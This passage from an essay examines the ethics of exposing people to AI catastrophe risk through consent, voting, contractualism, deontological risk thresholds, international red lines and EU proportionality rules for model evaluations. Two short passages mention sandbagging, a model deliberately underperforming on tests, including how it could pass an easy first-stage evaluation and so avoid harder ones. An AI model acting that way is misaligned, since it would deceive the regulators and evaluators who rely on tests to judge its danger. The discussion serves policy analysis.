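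Developers could strengthen their case under this test by limiting the danger, sharing the profits widely and making the medicines cheap in poor countries. These steps would be enough only if the benefits were worth more to each person than the added risk, which is hard to show when nobody knows the risk. Hansson's criterion also requires developers to justify exposing this particular farmer, so a favourable total for humanity is not enough.

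The kind of benefit matters too. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, compares two people who drive fast and endanger pedestrians. One is taking an injured stranger to hospital to save him from chronic pain, while the other only wants to increase someone's pleasure. The second trip seems much harder to justify, even if the pleasure were very great.

Knutsson also thinks a risk is worse when the person who decides on it benefits and someone else faces the danger. He doubts that pleasure has any positive value, but one can accept the contrast between the two trips without sharing that doubt. A general-purpose system may both help a doctor treat patients and amuse a teenager, so its developer can't justify the whole risk by pointing to the patients alone.

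### Asking everyone

In medicine, informed consent means that the patient understands the risks and is free to refuse. Häggström considers extending the idea to AI and finds a dilemma. If each person may refuse, one person can stop any project that affects many people, and most technological progress would end. Hansson argued in a 2006 paper that if some people have to accept the risk against their will, the procedure isn't informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

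The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2016) took up the same question for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which Häggström thinks may be the closest comparison. If a country sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, it would change the weather for everyone, and nobody could escape the effects by moving. Unlike a patient's refusal of surgery, one person's refusal of geoengineering would decide the matter for everyone else, including people who might die of heat without the project.

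Giving everyone a veto over AI would protect people less than it seems to. If a healthy person blocked a useful system, a sick person who never consented to the block might die without it. Hansson points out that letting people veto one another's cars and coal fires would lead to a society of stalemates.

People can sometimes consent to a risk whose odds are unknown. A patient can consent to an experimental operation even if nobody knows how likely it is to succeed, as long as the surgeon tells her so. But she can't consent for the people in the next ward. Similarly, a customer who accepts a chatbot's terms of use may accept some risk to herself, but she has no authority to accept a risk of extinction for her neighbours.

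Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position was as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed they would also know how common each position was, and thought they would choose the society with the highest expected welfare. If a fifth of the population were migrant workers, for example, each chooser would assume a 20% chance of becoming one.

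In the case of AI, Harsanyi's choosers might accept a small risk of extinction for large benefits, while Rawls's would focus on whoever fared worst. Hansson concludes that hypothetical agreement doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how each philosopher tells the choosers to handle risk. Hypothetical agreement also doesn't give anyone a chance to refuse. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient couldn't defend himself by saying that she would have agreed if she had been more reasonable.

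### Deciding by vote

Häggström proposes collective consent through democratic elections instead. AI risk would have to be central to the campaigns, and voters would have to be well informed about it. He thinks such consent is necessary even if AI never causes an existential catastrophe, because the developers' plans would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. In August 2025, he saw neither such elections nor well-informed voters.

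A vote gives each person some influence without letting any one person block the decision. Governments already impose risks this way. A legislature that raises the speed limit expects some additional deaths, and people who opposed the change still have to share the road. They can try to lower the limit again at the next election, but people outvoted on a risk of extinction may never get another chance to vote. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority, at least for systems that could do irreversible harm.

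Consent is harder to obtain across national borders. If an American AI system might cause a global catastrophe, even a unanimous American vote to accept the risk would leave out about 96% of the people it might kill, many of whom live under governments that don't hold free elections. A treaty between governments would cover more people, but a dictator's signature is poor evidence that his subjects consent. The treaty might still protect them better than no treaty if it restricted developers.

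Voters would also depend on information from companies that have an interest in the result. Véliz also worries about the opposite pressure, and told The Irish Times that frightened people may give more power to those who don't deserve it in return for a promise of safety. Independent testing would help with both dangers, because voters could hear from experts who neither sell the system nor campaign against it.

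Voters also don't need to judge every new model, just as passengers don't vote on whether a particular aircraft may fly. A legislature can set the standard for AI and leave the testing to specialists. The legislature would then have authorised the standard, and voters could hold legislators to account for it at an election. An opinion poll wouldn't give the same authority, because people answer polls quickly and without responsibility for the result, and a change of wording can change the majority. A poll can still be useful evidence that the public has not agreed to something its leaders claim to do on its behalf.

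Children and future people have no vote. On a person-affecting view, extinction can't wrong the people who would have been born later, because they will never exist. Future people's lack of a vote matters more if the catastrophe leaves humanity alive. People born under a permanent tyranny would suffer from a decision they could neither influence nor reverse. Someone would have to represent them when it was made, and even a good representative would have to guess what they would want.

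### Prospects and victims

Contractualism draws on the idea of consent. It requires that an act be justifiable to each person, though nobody has to actually agree to it. An act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone affected could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon's version forbids adding up small benefits to outweigh a large harm. For example, one should save a dying woman rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, because none of them has a complaint as strong as hers.

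In practice, almost nobody knows in advance whom a policy will harm. A contractualist can judge a policy ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone acts, or ex post, by what eventually happens to the people it harms. The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach with an example that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes and then criticises.

In one thought experiment, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, and the outcome for one child doesn't affect the others. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but can't help the other 1,000, and doctors already know who they are.

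Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to about 1,000 deaths, but Frick thinks they are very different. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8. Vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child, so the doctors could tell each child that they had done what was best for her. They couldn't say this to the 1,000 children they knew Vaccine 3 would not save.

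The ex post approach also rejects Vaccine 2, because some children will almost certainly die, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. This is hard to accept, because every child would have reason to prefer Vaccine 2. Applied consistently, the approach would also forbid many useful activities that are bound to kill someone eventually.

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon considers a principle that permits risky projects if the people responsible take a certain level of care. Someone injured despite the precautions has a reason to reject it, but others have a reason to object to stricter rules that would deprive them of the project's benefits. Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

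Rüger objects that the ex ante approach makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he will shoot. He can fire at one box of ordinary glass and kill the woman inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass would leave their occupants alive but disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see who is in the weak box, you should save her on both approaches.

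Now suppose the glass is opaque and nobody knows who is where. If the villain fires at the weak box, each hostage's prospects are worth 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he fires at the others, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.52. Under the ex ante approach, you should now let him kill the woman. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make this right, and thinks contractualists should improve the ex post approach instead.

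The objection matters for AI because a developer rarely knows whom its system will kill. Suppose an office assistant saves each user a little time but gives each a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal accident. Everyone may have better prospects with it, although a few will die so that many can finish work earlier. If the developer could cheaply find out who was in danger, it could not use Frick's argument to justify remaining ignorant, because his justification for acting on a child's general prospects assumes reasonable limits on what people must spend to learn more about her.

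### When everyone may die together

A fourth hypothetical vaccine is made in a single batch, with a 99.9% chance of working for every child and a 0.1% chance of working for none. Each child has the same prospects as with Vaccine 2, and the expected number of deaths is still 1,000. But with Vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will almost certainly die while the rest stay healthy, whereas with the single batch either all the children will die or, much more probably, none will.

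A small risk of extinction has the same structure, which in one way makes it easier to justify. The complaint that society sacrifices a few people for the comfort of the rest does not apply, because extinction would leave no one to enjoy that comfort. The choice is more like choosing for Ann alone, so someone who thinks she should take the chance has a reason to say the same about everyone.

In another way it is harder, because a parent might accept a 1% risk to her own life if she knew that her children would survive, but refuse a 1% risk that she and her children would all die. Her concern for her children is a personal reason, so contractualists can count it, although they exclude impersonal reasons such as the value of human history.

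Even if everyone died at once, death would not be equally bad for each person, and the benefits of taking the risk may be very unequal. Suppose an AI launch has a 5% chance of killing everyone immediately. If it succeeds, it will cure a dying patient, slightly lengthen a child's life, and do nothing for a man who has no access to the treatment.

| Person | Years left without launch | Years left if launch succeeds | Expected years with launch | Change |
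|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patient | 1 | 30 | 28.5 | +27.5 |
| Child | 70 | 72 | 68.4 | −1.6 |
| Man without access | 40 | 40 | 38 | −2 |

The launch fails Hansson's test, because it makes the child and the man worse off. But if complaints are measured in expected years, ex ante contractualism supports it. The patient would lose 27.5 years without the launch, and no one else's complaint is nearly as strong. Complaints can't be added together, so this holds even if a billion people are in the child's position. The child's complaint becomes stronger than the patient's only when the risk of extinction exceeds about 30%. Curing one patient could therefore justify a large risk to eight billion people, even though the theory was designed to protect individuals from the majority.

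A contractualist can resist this by giving more weight to a complaint against being endangered than to one against not being helped. In the vaccine example, the virus already threatens every child, so each vaccine is a rescue. The launch would rescue the patient but create a new danger for the child.

The patient may also have a weaker claim if there is another way to help her. A narrower AI system might find a treatment without putting anyone else at risk, or she could try an experimental drug that endangers only her. If only the launch could save her, her complaint would be serious, and the people who refused it would owe her a justification beyond the fact that she was outvoted.

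If the ex post approach counted every possible death at full strength, it would forbid the launch however safe it was. Even at a risk of one in 10<sup>30</sup>, a child who died in the catastrophe would lose 70 years, more than the patient could ever gain. To avoid this result, the approach has to give less weight to very unlikely deaths, and the more it does so, the closer it comes to judging people's prospects beforehand.

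### Power without harm

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said the companies might need real-world experience, but "I do not want to be their real-world mistake".

The boy was unhurt, but Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the tests wronged the residents anyway. They use a republican idea of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her life at will and with impunity. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. In the same way, people who can't avoid or contest a risk depend on the goodwill of whoever controls it. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, the companies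 moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents.

Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore extend Hansson's criterion to require that the system of risk-taking not involve domination. This matters for AI because a company could share its profits with everyone on Earth and still decide alone how much danger to expose them to. People would be richer from the payments but still dependent on the company's judgement.

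Voluntary safety rules have the same weakness, because the company that writes them can rewrite them. Häggström notes that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework listed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, among the abilities the company was studying but not yet testing for under the framework. The decision may have been sensible, but the public had no power to reverse it.

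One objection is that this argument condemns too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park also imposes a small risk on others at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that domination is only one reason against an act, and that the benefits of games and driving can outweigh it. AI developers could say the same about their products. But domination, unlike many dangers, can often be reduced without giving up the benefits. An independent body with the power to inspect a system, hear objections and stop its release could still allow the release when the case for it was good enough.

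Another objection is that domination comes from an existing relationship rather than from the risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss a cleaner whose employers sent her to work during the Covid-19 pandemic without telling her she might be exposed to the virus. Critics could say the problem was the power her employers already had over her. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that controlling her exposure to disease extended that power into a new part of her life. The objection is weaker still for AI, since most of the people at risk have never worked for the developers, and many have never used their products. They also can't escape the risk the way a swimming pupil can leave a coach who takes too many chances.

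The account applies less well to babies and animals, because republican freedom is an ideal for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm consider the twin girls whose genes a Chinese researcher edited as embryos, exposing them to unknown risks. They accept that such an act may be wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care. The same could be said of risks to people not yet born.

A regulator could also dominate people if it could seize any computer or close any laboratory without answering to a court. Courts and elections can limit that power, but they don't guarantee good decisions. If a legislature approved a dangerous system after a fair and open debate, the people at risk would have less reason to complain of domination, but the system would be no less likely to kill them.

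## Harms that no benefit may justify

A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out her organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* reports that people universally condemn this. Deontologists explain the reaction by appealing to constraints, which prohibit some kinds of act even when those acts would have the best results. If there is a constraint against exposing humanity to catastrophe, no cure, wealth or vote could justify a developer in breaking it.

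An absolute constraint has no exceptions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives two examples. Kant thought that people must keep their promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe thought that nobody may ever knowingly punish a person for a crime he did not commit. Threshold deontologists also accept constraints, but think that each one may be broken when enough is at stake. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls these threshold constraints. A threshold deontologist might forbid the surgeon to kill the visitor to save five patients, or fifty, but allow it if the visitor's blood held the only cure for a plague that would kill a million.

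The threshold is hard to locate. If a million lives are enough and five are not, some number in between must be the first that is enough, and nobody has a good reason to pick a particular number. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, questions whether a mathematical function is the right way to describe these limits. A threshold deontologist can reply that the boundary is vague, like the one between a hill and a mountain, and that five lives are still clearly too few.

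### Catastrophe as a reason on both sides

An absolutist may argue that risking a catastrophe is never permissible, while a threshold deontologist may argue that breaking other moral rules is permissible when necessary to prevent one.

Suppose officials believe that a laboratory is about to switch on a system with a 5% chance of killing 20 million people, and that they can stop it only by locking up its staff without trial. If the rule against detention without trial has an exception for when a million lives are at stake, the officials must decide whether an expected one million deaths qualifies. If it does, anyone with a frightening enough forecast can suspend the rule. Forecasters who considered the same AI catastrophe have given probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

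The laboratory can use the same argument. Its directors may believe that the system would save most of the tens of millions of people who die each year. If stakes of that size override constraints, they might override the constraint against endangering the public. One could allow the exception only to people who are preventing a disaster, not to those who merely offer a benefit. But Bostrom's comparison with a dying patient shows how hard it can be to distinguish preventing a disaster from offering a benefit.

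An absolutist rejects both arguments. Her constraint can cover what people do without covering everything they fail to prevent, so a developer can always comply by not building the system. A simple ban on irreversible harm leaves no way to comply, because it forbids both deployment and delay.

The drawback of an absolute rule is that a person must keep it even when breaking it would prevent worse violations. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives the example of someone who may not tell a lie even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. Critics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy find something self-absorbed in avoiding wrongdoing oneself while the world gets much worse. The criticism is strongest against governments, because other people may die as a result when officials refuse to break a moral rule.

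### When nobody knows whether the rule applies

The surgeon knows he would be killing the visitor, but a developer doesn't know whether its system will cause a catastrophe. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that absolutists have no acceptable way to deal with such uncertainty. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. You can't tell whether he means to kill them or hasn't noticed them. Your moral theory allows you to kill a murderer to save his victims but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person.

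If the prohibition on harming an innocent person applied only when you were certain he was innocent, it would forbid almost nothing, because people are almost never certain of anything. Under the same requirement, a developer could release a system that was 99% likely to kill everyone, as long as the possible benefits were large enough.

You might instead decide that the ban on killing innocent people applies if there is any chance that the person is innocent. Then you could never shoot him, however strong the evidence against him. By the same standard, almost every act would be wrong, just as it would under a right against all risk. Huemer points out, for example, that anything you do today might break a promise you have forgotten.

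The remaining possibility is a risk threshold, a probability of harm above which the prohibition applies. In threshold deontology, by contrast, the threshold is the amount at stake above which a prohibition stops applying.

Suppose the limit on the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and a developer has two unrelated systems. Each has a 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe and would bring great benefits, so the developer may release either one, whether or not it releases the other. If it releases both, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.991 × 0.991), or about 1.8%, which breaks the rule.

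Two acts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Huemer imagines a bomb-disposal officer who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red or the blue wire, but will set it off if she cuts both, because the first cut changes what the second will do. But the two AI systems don't affect each other, so it is hard to see why releasing both should be wrong if neither release is wrong by itself. Lee-Stronach notes in *Morality, Uncertainty* that whether the rule permits the acts seems to depend on whether one describes them singly or together. A developer could exploit this by splitting one release with a 1.8% risk into two that each pass.

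### How absolutists have answered

One answer is to apply the limit to the total risk from a series of acts. Huemer thinks this would make criminal justice impossible. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, millions of trials would take the total far above it. If jurors counted the risks other juries had taken, the standard of proof would rise with every conviction in the country. If each juror counted only the risks from juries she had served on, a defendant's fate could depend on how often his jurors had served before.

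The objection is weaker for catastrophic risk. Every AI system that could kill everyone endangers the same people, so they have reason to care about the total risk, whereas each wrongful conviction falls on a different person. It doesn't seem absurd that one company should have to hold back because others have used up the allowance, since fishing quotas work similarly. But a single release with a 0.9% risk would use up almost all of a 1% limit, so someone would have to divide up the allowance, or companies would race to use it first.

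Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the risk threshold differently, arguing that it avoids the paradox if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each of two skiers can object only to the chance that you will wrongly kill him. If each chance is below the threshold, you may shoot both.

Huemer replies by imagining a soldier who can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the limit is 10% for each person, he may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying. The individualist defence has a further problem with extinction, because two systems that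 each carry a 0.9% risk of killing everyone together expose each person to a 1.8% risk, so the paradox returns for every individual.

Tarsney suggests judging the risk of each choice separately and never adding the risks up. You may then shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, as long as you could have shot them one at a time. But if the only shot you can take is one bullet for both, that single choice exceeds the risk limit, and you may not shoot. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive. For AI, the proposal would permit one release after another at 0.9% each, which is the build-up of risk that Häggström warned against.

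He has a better answer to the complaint that any limit is arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a game. From best to worst, the possible outcomes are keeping a real promise, going to the game when you had promised nothing, painting when you had promised nothing, and breaking a real promise. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of this ranking, and more likely to reach some of them, so you should paint. Below 50%, this comparison no longer determines what you should do.

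A 50% limit would be absurdly high for a catastrophe. Tarsney presents it as a minimum, and accepts that 49% is far too great a chance of punishing an innocent person. Absolutists who want a stricter limit for graver wrongs need another argument for it.

Lee-Stronach claims to have proved that critics are right about any absolutist theory that judges an act by its own risk alone. He thinks theories that also consider the alternatives can avoid the problem. For example, a theory might forbid an option when another would involve less wrongdoing of the most serious kind. Such a rule never forbids everything, because some option always involves the least. But a developer who had to minimise the chance of catastrophe in this way would have to give up even the largest benefit for the slightest reduction in that chance.

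A constraint could also forbid only intentional harm, which would make it easier to obey because people usually know what they intend even when they don't know what will happen. Huemer objects that you can intend to shoot someone without knowing whether he is innocent, so you still may not know whether you are obeying the constraint. For AI, the more serious weakness is that most of the feared catastrophes would be accidents. A developer who foresaw a 20% chance of extinction but didn't want it to happen would not break the constraint.

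Huemer recommends replacing absolute constraints with reasons of very large but finite weight, which shrinks in proportion to the probability of breaking the constraint. If it takes saving a million people to justify killing an innocent person for certain, then saving 10,000 could justify a 1% chance of killing one. Two acts that each carry a 0.9% chance would need benefits of 9,000 lives each, or 18,000 together, so acts that are justified separately are also justified together and the paradox doesn't arise. Tarsney thinks this abandons most of what makes deontology distinctive. A large enough benefit could justify any risk under this view, but the benefit required may be far larger than an ordinary calculation of expected deaths would demand.

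### The Seoul commitments

Governments and companies have also tried to say which AI risks nobody should accept. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Krystal Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and that 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies were to define the risks they would treat as intolerable.

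Companies have since published safety frameworks, which mostly set limits on capabilities. When a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon, the company must respond, for instance by pausing deployment or protecting the model better against theft.

Krystal Jackson and colleagues criticise these limits as largely qualitative. A company may promise to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, but the phrase is too imprecise to enforce consistently. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in five hundred. The company could describe this as a rise of only a tenth of a percentage point, while a critic could say the chance had doubled. Jackson and colleagues also point out that testing what a model can do doesn't show how likely anyone is to use the ability, or how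 much harm would follow.

Researchers have proposed more exact limits. In an earlier paper, Krystal Jackson and colleagues used a network of linked probabilities to estimate whether an AI-assisted cyberattack would exceed a set level of risk, given the victims' defences. Exceeding that level could trigger a pause or a compulsory audit. This makes the rule clearer, but the probabilities still depend partly on expert guesses. Touzet and colleagues would demand guarantees against events that are unacceptable in all circumstances and use probabilities for the rest. No government or company has signed either proposal.

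### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025, Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. One supporter, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to head the organisation that oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons.

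The signatories want governments to agree on strongly enforced limits by the end of 2026. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), calls these "do-not-cross" limits. The signatories did not settle what the limits should be. Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* lists some of their suggestions, including bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI systems that impersonate people. These suggestions concern uses and behaviour, whereas the companies' frameworks concern capabilities.

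Krystal Jackson and colleagues (2026) describe laws that are all regional, so none is the worldwide agreement the signatories asked for. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it requires the largest developers to assess and publish such risks, not to avoid them. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents.

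### Which of these are absolute

The companies' limits are not absolute, even for risks the companies call intolerable. Most are capability thresholds, which require a response once a model can do something dangerous but don't set a maximum probability of catastrophe. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model can add safeguards and carry on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary risk management similarly, as eliminating a risk or reducing it to an acceptable level. An absolutist would say that some things remain wrong however well one manages them.

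The proposed red lines come closer to absolute constraints, but how close depends on what they forbid. A government knows whether it is running a system to watch all its citizens, so it can obey an absolute ban on doing so without estimating probabilities. A ban on deliberately designing biological weapons would work the same way.

A developer cannot be sure that its model will never help a terrorist design a weapon or never pretend to be human. A ban that covers any chance of this would block almost every release, while one that covers only what the developer is certain will happen would prevent almost nothing. A workable ban on the behaviour of AI systems, or on catastrophic outcomes, therefore needs a risk threshold. That threshold should apply to the combined risk from all releases that endanger the same people.

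Even a ban on deliberate uses is absolute only if governments would keep it in an emergency. If a terrorist had released an engineered virus, and watching everyone's movements were the only way to find him in time, many governments would want an exception to a ban on mass surveillance. A treaty with that exception would apply a form of threshold deontology, and its drafters would have to specify how great the emergency must be and who may declare it.

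## Proportionality

A harm or burden is proportionate if it is not excessive in relation to the good it serves. Even when a government allows mass surveillance in an emergency, for example, the amount of surveillance is usually expected to be proportionate. In debates about AI, people apply the word both to the risks of a model and to the rules meant to reduce them. A critic may call a release disproportionate because it endangers the public too much for the good it does, while a company may say the same of a safety rule it considers too burdensome for the safety it brings, and both could be right about the same model.

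### Harm to bystanders

Just war theory is the branch of ethics about when and how states may fight. It requires that the expected harm to bystanders, both from a war as a whole and from each attack, not be excessive in relation to the good pursued. Thomas Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, explains that an air force may bomb a vital munitions factory even if a few civilians nearby will die, but may not kill thousands for a trivial military gain.

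Jeff McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, distinguishes proportionality from necessity. Judging proportionality means comparing an act of defence with doing nothing, while judging necessity means comparing it with other ways of averting the same threat. If the only way to avoid a vicious pinch is to kill the pincher, killing him is necessary but disproportionate, and the victim has to put up with the pinch. Hurka recalls in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) that many people objected to the 2003 Iraq War on grounds of necessity, arguing that UN inspectors could have dealt with any Iraqi weapons of mass destruction just as well.

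McMahan also distinguishes two kinds of proportionality, according to whether the people harmed are liable to the harm. Narrow proportionality applies to people who are liable because they are responsible for a threat to others. Even an attacker is liable to only a limited amount of harm. Wide proportionality applies to harm to which the victims are not liable. Such harm can be justified only as the lesser evil, and it must be much less than the harm it prevents. For example, a pilot may not kill ten civilians as a side effect of saving twenty others.

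Suppose an AI developer finds that a customer is trying to design a deadly virus. Closing his account raises a question of narrow proportionality, which is easy to answer. If the developer also cuts off everyone else at his university, the innocent biologists there can complain that the harm to them is disproportionate in the wide sense. The earlier decision to release the model is also a matter of wide proportionality, because the people a virus would kill are innocent too.

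In judging whether a war is proportionate, Hurka counts only goods that belong to its just causes, such as resisting an invasion or, once there is an invasion to resist, disarming the invader. The Second World War ended the Depression, but an otherwise disproportionate war doesn't become acceptable because it will revive the economy or speed up scientific research. He sets no such limit on harms, so a war's damage to the economy does count against it.

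By this standard, a developer could not use its profits to justify a risk of mass death. But Hurka's restriction assumes that a war has a definite aim. A general-purpose system has thousands of uses, and its developer could call any of them the aim afterwards. McMahan's account is easier to apply to AI. He thinks economic benefits can count when they go to the same people who suffer economic harm. If an army destroys an arms dealer's warehouse, the dealer's extra sales from the war may make up for the loss, but hardly for somebody else's death. Like Knutsson, he also gives more weight to preventing harm than to making well-off people better off.

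Misuse is harder to assess because the harm would come through someone else's choice. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause for war, but Hurka notes that most people think fighting would have been horribly wrong because it risked nuclear war. NATO could have ignored that risk if harms that other people wrongly choose to inflict didn't count at all, but Hurka and McMahan both think such harms do count. McMahan finds it most plausible that they count for somewhat less than harms one causes directly. Hurka thinks they may even count in full, but leaves the question open.

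Hurka considers a compromise that would give a harm less weight only if the victim chose it or if the other person merely made an existing harm worse. A terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon causes a new harm, so his victims would count in full. Under all of these views except the one both men reject, a developer cannot dismiss an attack as the terrorist's responsibility alone.

### Harms that nobody intends

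Under the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that she may not cause as a means. A pilot may bomb a factory knowing that some civilians will die, for instance, but may not bomb civilians to break the enemy's morale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version from 1949 with four conditions:

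- the act itself is good or at least morally neutral;
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one; and
- there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

A developer that foresees misuse but doesn't want it can usually meet all but the last of these conditions. Releasing software isn't wrong in itself. The developer hopes that customers will find medicines and that nobody will build a weapon, and the medicines don't come from the weapons. The condition about means could fail if a company released a model early to learn from the attacks people carried out with it, because the attacks would then be its means of improving the next model.

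For most releases, permissibility will therefore depend on whether the reason is serious enough. The encyclopedia warns against the common mistake of thinking a harm is permissible merely because nobody intended it. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine couldn't defend himself by saying he only wanted to stop the pain.

The encyclopedia also suggests adding a condition that people try to minimise the harm they foresee and consider less harmful alternatives. It cites Michael Walzer, who argued in 1977 that people must accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to reduce that harm. This condition would probably cost a developer the most, since it may have to give up sales or release its model after a competitor's.

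### The burden on the developer

In European Union law, proportionality limits what public authorities may impose on people and companies, so it protects AI developers from excessive regulation. A measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim with at least minimal effectiveness, necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

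Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic, or large-scale, risks their models pose. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much testing a regulator may demand. The article, published in *Science* that February, grew out of workshops that the European Commission's AI Office organised. Several of its authors work at the AI Office, but the Joint Research Centre (2026), the Commission's scientific service, notes that the article does not represent the office's views.

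Mougan and colleagues call an evaluation suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. They name four marks of an informative evaluation:

- It is realistic, so it includes the incomplete information and human factors of a real attack.
- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in a model's ability, which it can't do if every model passes or every model fails.
- It is specific to the risk in question.
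- It is rigorous, meaning that it follows the standards of measurement science.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with a smaller burden. The burden includes money, staff, computing time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. To check the balance, the regulator weighs the information an evaluation provides against its burden, taking into account how dangerous the model seems and how large the company is.

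Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing methods of testing for this ability. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest, shows the model the sections of code where testers have planted flaws. This makes the task much easier than a real attack, so a model's failure is reassuring, but its success proves little. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work and has a wider range of tasks, so it can show how far a model gets. However, testers have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the most reliable results, but appears to cost the most.

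All three methods pass the necessity test, because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others can provide with as few resources. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there are signs of danger. This would save a lot of work on weak models. But a model that deliberately underperformed, as Häggström fears, could score low on the easy test, and the regulator would then not require the harder ones.

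They also use staged testing to reconcile proportionality with precaution, another binding principle of EU law. Evaluators keep testing until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The need for confidence is given considerable weight against the burden of testing, so an uncertain danger can justify expensive tests. This is a step forward, but it settles only how much to find out about the risk. Evaluators might become quite sure that a model carries a 1% risk of disaster and still not know whether 1% is too much.

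The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves that judgement largely to the developer. Companies that sign it must set out and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk. They also agree that the thoroughness of their assessments should be proportionate to the risk, and that smaller companies should be able to use simpler procedures. That may be fair to the companies, but someone who might die in an attack has no reason to care about the developer's size.

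Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, nobody should use AI beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim, and whoever chooses an AI method should be able to show that it is proportional to that aim. A human should also have the final say when a decision may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. This rule suits a hospital that uses AI to choose treatments, but it adds little to the decision to release a model, which humans already make. UNESCO also doesn't say how much harm a given benefit would justify.

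### A model that finds drugs

A hypothetical case shows how much the tests' results can differ. A company has a model that would speed up drug discovery and save 30,000 lives over ten years. Because the model can also provide detailed information about viruses, releasing it would add one percentage point to the chance of a terrorist attack that kills a million people over the same period, an increase of 10,000 expected deaths.

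The company could instead add a filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses. This would remove nine tenths of the added risk, but also a tenth of the benefit, because some medical researchers need the answers. The EU's code encourages companies to develop such targeted measures, which reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's medical abilities.

| Option | Lives saved by new drugs | Expected deaths from an attack |
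|---|---|---|
| Full release | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Filtered release | 27,000 | 1,000 |
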